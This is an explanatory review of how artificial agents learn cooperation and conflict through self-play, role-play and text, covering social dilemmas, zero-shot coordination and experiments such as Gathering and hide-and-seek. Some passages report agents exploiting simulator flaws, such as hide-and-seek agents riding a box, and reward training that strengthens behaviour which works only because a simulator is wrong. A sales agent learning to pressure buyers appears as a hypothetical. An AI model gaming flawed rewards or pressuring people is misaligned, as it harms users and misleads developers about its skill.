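# Learning cooperation and conflict through simulated social interaction in artificial agents

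## Agents, social dilemmas and three kinds of simulation

Researchers use simulated social interaction to teach artificial agents to share, take turns, bargain, and respond when others break an agreement. The agents practise with other programs, in games or role-played conversations, or learn from written accounts of how people treat each other. Such practice is inexpensive and easy to repeat, and nobody gets hurt when an agent behaves badly. It is less clear whether an agent that has practised only in simulation can behave well with strangers in unfamiliar social situations.

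### How an agent learns

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions that affect what happens next. Agents range from a small program that moves a dot around a grid to the assistants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which use tools and act on the web with little human oversight. An agent's partner is any other agent or person it interacts with, even a hostile one.

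An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into actions. In most current systems that rule is a neural network, a web of connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to higher long-run reward more likely. To calculate long-run reward, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) multiplies each reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, and adds up the results. At the paper's default γ of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37% of an immediate one. This weighting matters for social behaviour because the benefit of treating a partner decently often comes late.

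In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model that has already had its main training and train it further to reproduce a set of examples, without trial and error. This is usually a language model, which has learned to write by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program describes a situation to it in words and carries out the action it writes down. A model fine-tuned on transcripts of generous negotiators will tend to imitate their generosity whether or not generosity improves its results, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning stays generous only as long as the reward favours it.

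A learning agent also needs partners to practise with, and the most convenient is itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as interaction with copies or past versions of the agent itself. These partners are always available and improve as the agent does, but they don't give it practice with unfamiliar agents.

### The prisoner's dilemma

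The standard example of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which comes from work by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation in 1950. It is named for two prisoners, each tempted to confess even though it harms the other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* has a version with caps that is easier to follow. Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red, but each likes the other's colour better. Both would rather have two caps than one, and either cap than none. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hand over the cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Each player gets 5 points for ending up with two caps, 3 for only the preferred cap, 1 for only the original cap, and 0 for none.

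| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | Bill 3, Rose 3 | Bill 0, Rose 5 |
| **Bill defects** | Bill 5, Rose 0 | Bill 1, Rose 1 |

If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 3 by handing over his and 5 by keeping it. If she keeps hers, he gets 0 by handing his over and 1 by keeping it. Defecting is better for him either way, and the same reasoning holds for Rose, so both keep their caps and get 1 when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of policies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. This argument relies on counterfactual payoffs, meaning what Bill would have received had he acted differently. To see that defecting is better against a given choice by Rose, he must compare two cells of the table, only one of which can actually occur.

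In a strict social dilemma, each party gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Leibo and colleagues use a somewhat wider definition. Players must do better by cooperating with each other than by both defecting (here 3 against 1), being exploited (3 against 0), or taking turns exploiting each other (3 against an average of 2.5 a round). They must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed, fear or both. Greed is the extra a player gets by defecting against a cooperator (5 instead of 3), and fear is what a player saves by defecting against a defector (1 instead of 0). The prisoner's dilemma has both, but either is enough to meet the definition.

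Repeating the game changes the players' incentives, because each can reward or punish what the other did earlier. The simplest way to do this is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Three simple policies earn the following totals over ten rounds against three partners.

| The player's policy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit for tat |
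|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Over ten rounds against a partner who reciprocates, constant defection earns 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the rest), while constant cooperation earns 30. A player who knows which round is last can cooperate until then, defect without being punished, and finish with 32. But if both players reason this way, both will defect in round ten. Cooperating in round nine then can't win cooperation in round ten, so they will defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round.

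An uncertain ending removes that problem. Let w be the probability, after each round, that there will be another. Always cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner then yields an expected total of 3/(1 − w). Always defecting yields 5 + w/(1 − w), which is less when w is above one half. A player could also alternate, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next while the partner retaliates, for 5/(1 − w²). Cooperation yields more than this when w exceeds two thirds, meaning that games last more than three rounds on average. Even then, cooperation isn't guaranteed. If both players always defect, neither gains by being the only one to stop, so mutual defection is an equilibrium for any w.

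The table also shows, on a small scale, why training partners matter so much. An agent that has practised only with unconditional cooperators will learn to defect every time, and will then score 14 against its first tit-for-tat partner when it could have scored 30 by cooperating. If an agent practises only with reciprocators, "always cooperate" and "tit for tat" produce identical moves and scores, so the training reward can't distinguish them, and the difference appears only when the agent meets a defector. A study that measures only the agent's own reward would also count the 50 points from defecting against an unconditional cooperator as a success, even though the partner scored zero.

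Leibo and colleagues point out that real dilemmas unfold over time, that people cooperate to varying degrees, and that each side acts on partial information about the other. They therefore treat cooperation as a property of whole policies rather than single actions. They sort policies by some measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks its neighbour, then play cooperative and defecting policies against each other and put the long-run payoffs in a table like Bill and Rose's. If the payoffs pass the test above, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

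### Competition, cooperation and the ground between

In a purely competitive situation, such as chess or two-player poker, one party's gain is always the other's loss. Self-play is unusually trustworthy in these two-player games because an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who picks each option at random a third of the time will break even, on average, against anyone. This strategy is safe even against strangers, but it doesn't exploit their mistakes, so it also only breaks even against an opponent who plays rock every time.

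There is no such guarantee for purely cooperative situations, where the parties want exactly the same thing. These situations are difficult because they often have several good solutions, and the parties may choose different ones. Hammond and colleagues give the example of driving, where everyone can keep to the left or everyone can keep to the right, but mixing the two can be disastrous. Such a solution is called a convention, and it works only if the partners share it.

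Mixed-motive situations, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict, lie between the two and include every social dilemma. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of a football team whose players receive a bonus for each goal they score. They all still want to win, but each now also wants to be the one who shoots. This conflict is mild and not yet a social dilemma, since scoring still helps the team.

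Most of social life seems to belong in this middle region. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, consider the simplest games, with two players and two options each. Ranking the outcomes by preference gives 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually creates more common interest, if only because two players can ally against the third. Yet the best-known successes of multi-agent learning by then, in backgammon, chess, Go, poker and StarCraft, were all in games of pure conflict. They are weak evidence of how well self-play will work in other games, because pure conflict is the only kind of game in which an equilibrium strategy protects a player against unfamiliar opponents.

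### Game worlds, role-play and stories

The oldest of the three kinds of simulation is a game world populated by other learners. It may be just a payoff table, or a small landscape in which agents move about and compete for food. The rules determine the reward for every action, so an agent can try both defecting and cooperating and find out how much reward each brings. But the other agents are learning too. Each agent experiences the others as part of its environment, which therefore keeps changing, so a policy that earned high rewards early in training may stop doing so later.

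In role-played conversation, language models take on characters with goals of their own and negotiate, console or argue in ordinary sentences. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes how researchers first used such role-play to test social skill, in place of fixed question sets, and then began to train models on it. Sometimes one of the models plays a human customer or client, and is then called a user simulator. Conversation allows far more variety than a grid does, but it seldom has rules that fix the payoffs. Researchers commonly have another language model, the judge model, score the exchange, and an agent trained on that score learns to produce what the judge scores highly. Role-played conversation overlaps with game worlds, since language models can also play games with fixed payoffs.

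With stories and imagined scenarios, the learner reads about an encounter, or makes one up and thinks it through, without acting on anyone. This material is the easiest to obtain and covers the widest range of human situations. Its weakness is in showing the counterfactual payoffs described above. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, observe that a reader of social text sees one course of events and not the alternatives. If Rose gave Bill her cap and Bill kept his own, the reader has seen one of four possible outcomes. The story's author may fill in some of the rest by saying what tempted Bill or what he later regretted.

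### New partners, new situations, real people

Success in any of these simulations can carry over to new partners in a known situation, to new situations, or to real people, and each step is normally harder than the one before. A high score with training partners is not evidence of any of these. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* that agents who train together can become "overfit to one another's behavior", so that rising scores look like social skill when they mostly reflect a routine that works only within the group. They define social generalisation as doing well in unfamiliar social situations that include unfamiliar individuals, and their test puts trained agents into a familiar game world with agents they have never met.

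An agent that always succeeds with its training partner can fail when only the partner changes. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) illustrates this with two robots heading towards each other. Robots that learn by self-play settle, more or less by chance, on swerving left or swerving right, and either habit works every time within a pair. But when robots from two separate training runs are paired, they crash half the time. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) use the term "zero-shot coordination" for the task of building agents that avoid this failure. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training before it meets the new partner. New partners may still have something in common. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) notes that people who play the cooperative card game Hanabi often agree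 to follow a published set of conventions without ever having practised together. It is therefore worth asking, for any test, how unfamiliar the new partners really were.

A new situation changes the payoffs, the number of parties, the roles, or what each side can see. Even a small change can make a learned strategy fail. If the top payoff in the prisoner's dilemma drops from 5 to 2 and the others stay the same, cooperation becomes the best reply to a partner who cooperates, earning 3 instead of 2, though defection is still the best reply to a defector. An agent that learned to defect every time will keep defecting, and if its observations don't include the payoffs, it has no way to detect the change. Failure on inputs or tasks absent from training is called out-of-distribution failure.

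Real people tend to bring both unfamiliar habits and unfamiliar situations. The ordering is only a rule of thumb, since a patient human in a familiar game may be an easier partner than a program written to exploit newcomers. But no simulated partner is quite like a person, and agents often perform worse outside simulation as a result, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap. People also act on signals that a designer may never have thought to simulate. Dafoe and colleagues mention self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles but then struggled with assertive human drivers, even when those drivers only inched forward at an intersection.

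## Theoretical arguments for and against learning social behaviour by experiment

An agent can learn how others respond to it by experimenting or by studying records of what people have done. Language models have already learned from an enormous number of these records, so anyone who proposes practice in a simulation should be able to explain what it adds.

### What written records leave out

Downes and colleagues are answering researchers who have replaced the hand-written agents in models of society with language models. The replacement resembles the examples behind Richard Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson", that general methods with plenty of computing power beat methods built on human expertise, but in all of Sutton's examples the two methods were applied to the same task. A chess program that searches through millions of positions and one that follows a grandmaster's rules of thumb are both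 designed to win. A language model learns to predict text, which is a different task from dealing well with other parties, so skill at prediction may not carry over.

The rules of chess determine who wins from the moves played, so a model trained on game records can in principle learn what makes a move good. No such rules connect the choices in a written negotiation to their results. Downes and colleagues accept that a reader can sometimes infer payoffs from a text's description of motives and consequences, but the text shows only one course of events, which is compatible with many different payoffs for the choices that weren't made.

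A made-up example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a firm's records show that pushing hard ("take it today or lose it") closes 90% of sales, but its experienced sellers push only buyers who are already keen. The other half of buyers are wary. The sellers treat them gently, which works half the time, whereas pushing would work on just 20% of them. Gentleness would also have worked on 85% of the keen buyers.

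| | Keen buyers | Wary buyers | If used on everyone | In the firm's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Push hard** | 90% | 20% | 55% | 90% |
| **Be gentle** | 85% | 50% | 67.5% | 50% |

An agent that uses the records to learn which approach works better will push every buyer and succeed 55% of the time, whereas it would succeed 67.5% of the time if it were gentle with all of them. Copying the sellers exactly, by pushing keen buyers and being gentle with wary ones, would raise this to 70%. But the agent would then have to tell the two kinds of buyer apart, and the sellers may do that by tone of voice, which transcripts don't record.

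An agent that experiments doesn't need to know why the sellers acted as they did. If it picks its approach by tossing a coin, it is as likely to push a keen buyer as a wary one. After pushing a hundred buyers, it will usually have made between 45 and 65 sales, which is enough to rule out a 90% success rate.

The records would be enough if they showed which buyers were wary and included a few clumsy sellers who pushed the wary ones anyway. The reader could then estimate the 90% and the 20% separately and average them. A very large body of text may well contain both kinds of evidence, since people write at length about deals that went wrong. The counterfactual argument is therefore strongest where nobody writes down the relevant motives, or where sensible people never try the action.

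Records of people dealing with people also don't show how people treat an artificial agent. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) describes a hypothetical team leader, Alice, who spends weeks teaching an assistant to be considerate to her colleagues. The assistant keeps sending terse messages and assigning work unfairly, so the colleagues stop mentioning their constraints. It learned from conversations in which people did mention them, so it never asks about them, and Alice gives up on it. Its small mistakes had created a situation absent from its training data. Practice with simulated colleagues might have prepared it, if they also stopped mentioning their constraints when treated badly.

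### Whether a predictor has anything at stake

Downes and colleagues also argue that cooperation is a problem only for parties whose interests can conflict. A model that predicts how a negotiation will go loses nothing if the deal collapses, so it could describe cooperation with perfect accuracy and never face the problem. Groups of language models can still have social structure. They form conventions and spread opinions, which only requires each agent to pick things up from its neighbours. Bargaining, punishing cheats and setting up new norms are different because a party might do better by acting against the group.

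The paper distinguishes three meanings of "stake." An agent might have a balance that carries over from one round to the next and limits what it can do later. It might pursue an objective, which a model can do even when its weights no longer change. Or the outcomes it experiences might change its policy. According to the paper, text training lacks this third kind of stake, and no prompt can supply it. The argument is therefore that an agent must have learned from gains and losses within the kind of interaction it will face, which doesn't depend on whether a program can really care about anything.

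One objection is that developers already train assistants by reinforcement learning. Downes and colleagues reply that this training rewards a model for being a good assistant, regardless of how the fisherman or trader it plays fares in the simulation. Another objection is that people free-ride in laboratory games over trivial sums, so large stakes can't be necessary. The reply is that people bring a lifetime of competition and concern for their reputation into the laboratory. That is plausible, but if it takes a lifetime of real consequences to produce human behaviour, training agents on thousands of rounds of a simulated game may not be a substitute.

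The evidence so far is thin. Language models often cooperate where a self-interested player would defect, and the usual explanation is that developers have trained them to be helpful. Downes and colleagues cite work on one open model, Llama-3-8B, in which the tendency to cooperate was present before that training and weaker after it. This suggests that the tendency comes from the text the model learned from, though the finding concerns one pair of models and one game. It is also unclear why simulated populations are so uniformly cooperative. The models may keep producing their most typical answer, in which case more varied characters would bring out some free riders, or the simulated environments may be too crude. The 540-agent pilot by Downes and colleagues can't settle this, because no agent's choice affected any other agent.

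Downes and colleagues propose a better test, which would compare ordinary text predictors, the same predictors with a balance that persists, and agents whose training depended on the consequences of their choices. All three would play both purely competitive (zero-sum) and mixed-motive games. A population would pass if it contained conditional cooperators, free riders and punishers in roughly human proportions. They predict that only the agents trained on consequences will pass.

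Even if they are right, having a stake makes an agent responsive to incentives, but not necessarily cooperative. A sales agent rewarded for closing deals will learn which buyers give way under pressure. Unless the reward also reflects the buyer's interests, nothing will teach the agent to leave the buyer satisfied.

### Partners who keep creating new problems

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that other learners are a source of problems that no designer has to invent. They call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. Their example is a solitary version of Go in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a learner who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player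 places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has challenged players for millennia.

The mechanism works even if the agents have no curiosity. Each agent does whatever currently earns it the most reward. When its partner changes policy, the old behaviour stops being rewarded, and the agent drifts into behaviour it has never tried. In the sales example, buyers who practise against pushy sellers would learn to walk away, so the sellers would have to find another approach. Some buyers might then learn to feign reluctance.

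Cooperation can generate problems in the same way. People who share a fishery may each take too much, until the group agrees to punish anyone who overfishes. But punishing is a burden that everyone would prefer somebody else to take on, so the group now has a second social dilemma. If it hires guards, it has to find a way to keep them honest. Leibo and colleagues suggest that, in general, solving one social dilemma tends to create another.

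*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to the supply of training data. A learner with a fixed set of data, however large, can only learn relationships already in it. The paper's example is an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which could not have predicted the experiment's finding that light behaves as a wave. Reinforcement learners produce their own data by acting, but an agent alone in a small, unchanging world soon repeats the same actions and stops producing new data. Other agents prevent this by changing the world it learns from. They can also keep the difficulty at a useful level. A beginner can beat a copy of itself, but it would never beat a grandmaster and so would never receive a reward to learn from.

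Both papers describe cases where this can fail. In rock-paper-scissors, two adapting players can cycle from rock to paper to scissors indefinitely and learn nothing new after the first cycle. An agent can also forget how to beat its own earlier versions, which is why successful self-play programs keep many old policies as opponents. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that in two-player zero-sum games the range of worthwhile policies narrows as skill increases, until only a few remain, which beat each other in a cycle. They therefore expect sustained innovation only in other kinds of game, and they conceded in 2024 that existing multi-agent methods had not achieved it.

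The autocurriculum argument gives a reason to expect that agents will keep learning, but not that what they learn will be true of anyone other than the agents they trained with. This matters if the agents are meant to work with people, because new problems are useful only if they resemble the ones an agent will meet later. In Go they do, because the rules are the same against everyone. Simulated buyers and sellers, however, could spend years perfecting bluffs and counter-bluffs that no human customer would recognise.

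### How much a simulated person can teach

Some authors have argued that an AI would have to learn at the world's pace because knowledge requires interaction with the world. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) agrees that a learner needs feedback but says that it can come from static material. Chess players, for example, spend more time on published games than on live opponents. They predict the grandmaster's next move, look it up, and try to see what they missed.

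He then contrasts chess with social life. A program can simulate chess perfectly because the rules are completely specified, but a simulated person can only be as accurate as the simulator's current understanding of people. The learner can run the simulation to find out what that understanding implies, but needs outside data to find out whether the understanding is correct.

Suppose the designer of a sales simulator wrongly believes that pushing works on 60% of wary buyers, when the true figure is 20%, and gets everything else right. In the simulation, pushing everyone succeeds 75% of the time and gentleness succeeds 67.5% of the time. The agent will therefore learn to push, which will succeed with only 55% of real customers. Running a million more simulated sales would not correct the error, because it would only make the estimate of 75% more precise.

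Sotala nevertheless doubts that an AI would need much live experience. It could check its predictions against the vast record of human interaction in videos, forums, email lists and social media, and could also read psychology papers and guides to social skills. He wrote this before the rise of large language models, whose training on internet text comes close to what he described.

The counterfactual argument limits how far records can correct a simulator. A chess student who disagrees with a grandmaster's move can play another and see where it leads, but someone reading a transcript of a negotiation can't go back and make the buyer a different offer. If no seller in the records ever pushed a wary buyer, the records are equally consistent with a simulator in which pushing works 20% of the time and one in which it works 60% of the time. Records are therefore least useful for correcting a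 simulator about actions people avoid, which are the actions an agent would most need a simulator to learn about.

Real experience also has limits. Sotala reports a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters become good at their work because they face the same task repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Parole officers, personnel selectors and clinical psychologists do much worse. Many in this second group spend their careers judging other people. A parole officer who refuses to release a prisoner never learns how that prisoner would have behaved outside. A simulation can supply the missing feedback immediately and as often as the learner likes, though the feedback may be wrong.

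A defender of simulation can also reply that a language model has learned from far more human behaviour than any designer could write into a simulator, including many accounts of customers who left because a seller pressed them. Practice may still add something, because having information is different from using it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but finding out what follows from them takes an enormous amount of play. Similarly, a model might be able to predict that a wary buyer will leave if pressed, and press anyway because salespeople in its training text usually do. Training against simulated buyers could correct that without adding any new facts about people.

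This seems to be the best argument for role-played practice, and it reduces the circularity problem but does not remove it. A learner and a simulator trained on the same text tend to make the same mistakes, and reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Downes and colleagues cite evidence that simulators can sound like real people while getting consequential decisions wrong.

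A small amount of outside data may help considerably. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), researchers trained simulated drivers on roughly 60 years of self-play and added 30 minutes of recorded human driving, or 0.04% of the dataset they drew on. The drivers then coordinated much better with stand-ins for human drivers. This supports Sotala's view that recordings can correct a simulation. But some of the stand-ins were replays of recorded journeys, which can't react to what the agent does, so the experiment doesn't establish how well the agents would coordinate with people who respond to them.

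### When self-play comes with a guarantee

Self-play uses no outside data, and in some games none is needed. Suppose Ann and Ben practise a two-player zero-sum game until they reach an equilibrium, where each one's policy is a best reply to the other's. Ben's policy then earns him the most he can get against Ann's. Because his gain is her loss, it also leaves her with the least. If Ann keeps her policy and meets a stranger who plays differently from Ben, she will do at least as well as she did against Ben.

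This reasoning fails in other games, because a partner's best reply is not always the worst one for Ann. When Ann and Ben both keep to the left of the road, Ben's policy is also the best one for Ann, and a stranger who keeps to the right is far worse for her.

Self-play must also reach an equilibrium before any of this applies. One way to study whether it does is to measure regret, the difference between what a player earned and what it would have earned by repeating the best single action against the same opposing moves. In two-player zero-sum games, if both players keep their average regret close to zero, their policies averaged over the whole run approach an equilibrium. The latest policy may still be cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player can move from rock to paper to scissors for ever while its average policy settles at a third each. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) note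 in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that the guarantee of optimal play covers certain types of two-player zero-sum game, given a large enough model and enough computing power, but not collaboration with people.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the same pattern. It describes an agent that learned to play an online strategy game without human demonstrations. The agent held the top of the public one-against-one ladder over a two-month trial and beat the strongest human players. The paper leaves team games and games with several players for future work.

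Low regret can be harmful in a social dilemma. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) observes that mutual defection is the only outcome of the prisoner's dilemma in which neither player has any regret. If Bill and Rose cooperate for ten rounds, each earns 30 points. Constant defection against the same moves would have earned 50, so each has a regret of 20. But this calculation holds the partner's moves fixed, and against tit for tat constant defection earns only 14. A learner that tries to eliminate its regret will therefore tend to stop cooperating, even with a partner who would have rewarded cooperation.

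*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) collects other results of this kind. When learners adjust without using each other's payoffs, no procedure can guarantee that they reach an equilibrium in every game. Low-regret self-play guarantees only a weaker condition, in which no party would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout, and very poor outcomes can satisfy it. Learners that make occasional random moves also tend to settle on the safer of two equilibria, even when both learners would prefer the riskier one. Suppose two hunters get 4 points each for hunting a stag together, nothing for hunting a stag alone, and 3 for hunting a hare whatever the other does. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2 points from the stag and 3 from the hare, so two such hunters can keep hunting hares indefinitely.

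None of these results implies that self-play must fail in mixed-motive games. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) presents DUOS, an opponent-shaping method, which means that it takes account of how an agent's behaviour changes what its opponent learns. A version of DUOS trained only by self-play converged to mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, and Chicken, where each of two drivers wants the other to swerve. However, it was playing with learners of its own kind, so the result does not provide the guarantee against strangers that Ann has in zero-sum games.

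### Ten equally good conventions

The robots that learned separately to swerve left or right crash half the time, and they would fail more often if there were more workable conventions. With ten equally good conventions, two agents that learned separately would have a one in ten chance of settling on the same one, so they would fail nine times out of ten.

More training won't help, because the training score is already perfect. The problem also gets worse as the number of such conventions grows. If the task involves three, such as how to open, take turns and signal agreement, two strangers will match on all three once in a thousand attempts.

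Two independent training runs are more likely to end in the same convention if one convention is more probable than the others. If a run ends in convention i with probability pᵢ, two runs match with probability equal to the sum of the pᵢ². For ten equally likely conventions, this is 0.1. If 70% of runs end in one convention and the rest divide evenly among the other nine, it is 0.5. Training on human text may make some conventions more probable in this way, since different language models are trained on descriptions of many of the same customs. This gives them an advantage over agents that start from nothing, at least with partners who follow those customs.

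A little observation can help an agent more than any amount of self-play. If everyone in a town uses the same one of ten possible conventions, a newcomer can identify it by watching a single successful exchange. Learning from observation is harder when conventions depend on who the parties are and on their past interactions.

### A theorem about cooperating with strangers

Çelikok and colleagues study that harder case mathematically, building on their longer 2024 paper. In their model, a newcomer studies records of members of an existing population interacting with each other, then has to cooperate with one of them. Each pair plays the same simple game for a fixed number of rounds. Every player has a private type, which represents its preferences and determines its payoffs.

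The theory assumes that members of the population are consistent and compatible. A consistent agent very probably ends up with low average regret, whoever its partner is. Compatibility means that any two members will very probably do almost as well as in some equilibrium of the single-round game that no other equilibrium improves on for both. The newcomer succeeds if its partner does nearly as well as it would in the least favourable of those equilibria, regardless of the newcomer's own payoff.

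These assumptions alone are not enough for zero-shot cooperation. Loftin and colleagues prove this with a population whose members begin with a handshake, a short sequence of moves that reveals each player's type. With ten possible actions and a three-move handshake, a newcomer with no records will guess the right sequence once in a thousand tries, as with the three conventions above. A member that doesn't recognise the handshake will play to protect itself, and the newcomer may never find out what that member wanted.

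Copying members' behaviour from records soon becomes infeasible, because a member's next move may depend on everything that has happened so far and the number of possible histories grows exponentially. If two players each have two actions, there are four combinations of moves per round and over a trillion possible histories after twenty rounds. A newcomer that reaches a history missing from its records has to guess. If members punish a mistake for the rest of the game, a single wrong guess is ruinous, so the newcomer must imitate them perfectly to the end. Çelikok and colleagues suggest on these grounds that supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation, may be the wrong way to train an agent for long relationships with people.

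Consistency makes a shorter route possible, called imitate-then-commit, in which the newcomer no longer has to know what a member would do late in the game. The newcomer copies the population for the first few rounds, long enough to get through any handshake and establish a good pattern of play. It then commits to a fixed strategy against which the partner's best reply earns the partner at least as much as that pattern did. A consistent partner adapts to whatever it faces, so it will either continue the pattern or find something better for itself.

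The paper gives a limit on how far the partner's payoff can then fall short. Part of this limit comes from the chance that members don't behave as the theory assumes and from the small regret they may have. The rest is the error in the imitation, which shrinks as more games are recorded. For two actions, two types and five rounds of imitation, the formula requires about 36 million recorded games to bring that error down to 0.1. Imitating all twenty rounds would take more than a quintillion. Even the smaller number is impractical, but the formula covers the worst case, in which the newcomer can learn nothing about one history from another. Neural networks usually do better because they treat similar histories alike.

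Both assumptions are necessary. If members are compatible but not consistent, the newcomer must again imitate them perfectly. Members who are consistent but not compatible may do badly even with each other, and then the newcomer cannot learn to do well from any quantity of records.

The theorem supports Sotala to some extent, since the newcomer learns from recordings and runs no experiments beforehand. But it can do so because the recordings include every player's type and the newcomer knows the payoffs for each type, information that real records often lack. In the sales example, the agent would know whether the buyer in each transcript was keen or wary, and how much each kind of buyer valued every possible deal, so the counterfactual problem would hardly arise.

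The theorem is also of little use in a social dilemma. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single-round prisoner's dilemma, so a newcomer counts as successful if its partner gets about 1 point a round. Two people who reciprocate and earn 3 points a round would not qualify as members of the population, because their regret is too high. The theorem is useful for parties who need to coordinate despite different preferences, but it doesn't explain how an agent could learn to sustain cooperation with a stranger when defecting earns more in any single round.

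## Experiments with learning agents in simulated game worlds

Agents trained in game worlds usually have no records of other players to study before they act, unlike the newcomer in that theorem. They start with random moves, so whatever they learn about dealing with others comes from the rules of the game and the partners they practised with.

### Apples and wolves

In 2017 Leibo and colleagues used two such worlds to find out when self-interested learners come into conflict. In the first, Gathering, two agents share a grid where apples grow. Picking up an apple earns 1 point, and the apple grows back after a set delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples.

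The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each version and counted how often the agents fired. Agents became aggressive where apples were scarce or removals were long, and stayed fairly peaceful where apples were plentiful or removals were short. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, an agent gained nothing from being alone, and even the most patient agents did not learn to attack.

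In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is bigger if both are there. Increasing that distance, or the bonus for a joint capture, led to more joint captures. The agents learned to capture the prey jointly either by meeting first and then hunting together, or by having one find the prey and wait for the other.

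Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so the payoffs alone give no reason to expect different behaviour in them. Yet agents with larger neural networks fired more in Gathering but made fewer lone captures in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. The extra capacity made the harder behaviour learnable, which was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. The explanation is plausible, although it rests on two games and two network sizes.

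The agents in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) were influenced by how difficult a behaviour was to learn, which limits what such simulations can show about people. The paper describes the trained agents as an approximation to the rational agent of economics, but a perfectly rational agent would respond to the payoffs regardless of that difficulty.

In Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, patience helps cooperation because defection invites retaliation. Patient agents probably defected more in Gathering because an attack takes time now but brings more reward later, once the rival has gone. Agents with a larger store of past experience to learn from defected less in both games.

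The researchers played agents from different training runs against each other, but only to estimate the payoffs. They did not test whether an agent could adjust to an unfamiliar partner.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) is still a vivid demonstration of learners setting each other new problems. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders gain a point if they are all out of the seekers' sight and lose one if any of them is seen. The seekers get the reverse. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. The agents can drag objects and lock them in place, but they earn no points for doing so.

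At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp. After only 10 million more, the hiders started dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers expected the contest to end at this point. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built.

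Riding a box works only because the simulator lets an agent push itself along without touching the ground. Baker and colleagues report that their agents were very good at finding such flaws. A learner that practises with simulated people could similarly exploit mistakes in how those people behave.

Baker and colleagues trained the agents further on five solitary tasks to see what else they had learned, and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents first trained to explore for its own sake. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, two involving memory and navigation and one that required moving boxes to marked sites. They did slightly worse than the explorers at keeping track of hidden boxes. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same level as the agents trained from scratch but took slightly longer, even though they had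 built shelters during the game. The researchers suspect that the learned skills were too entangled to reuse separately.

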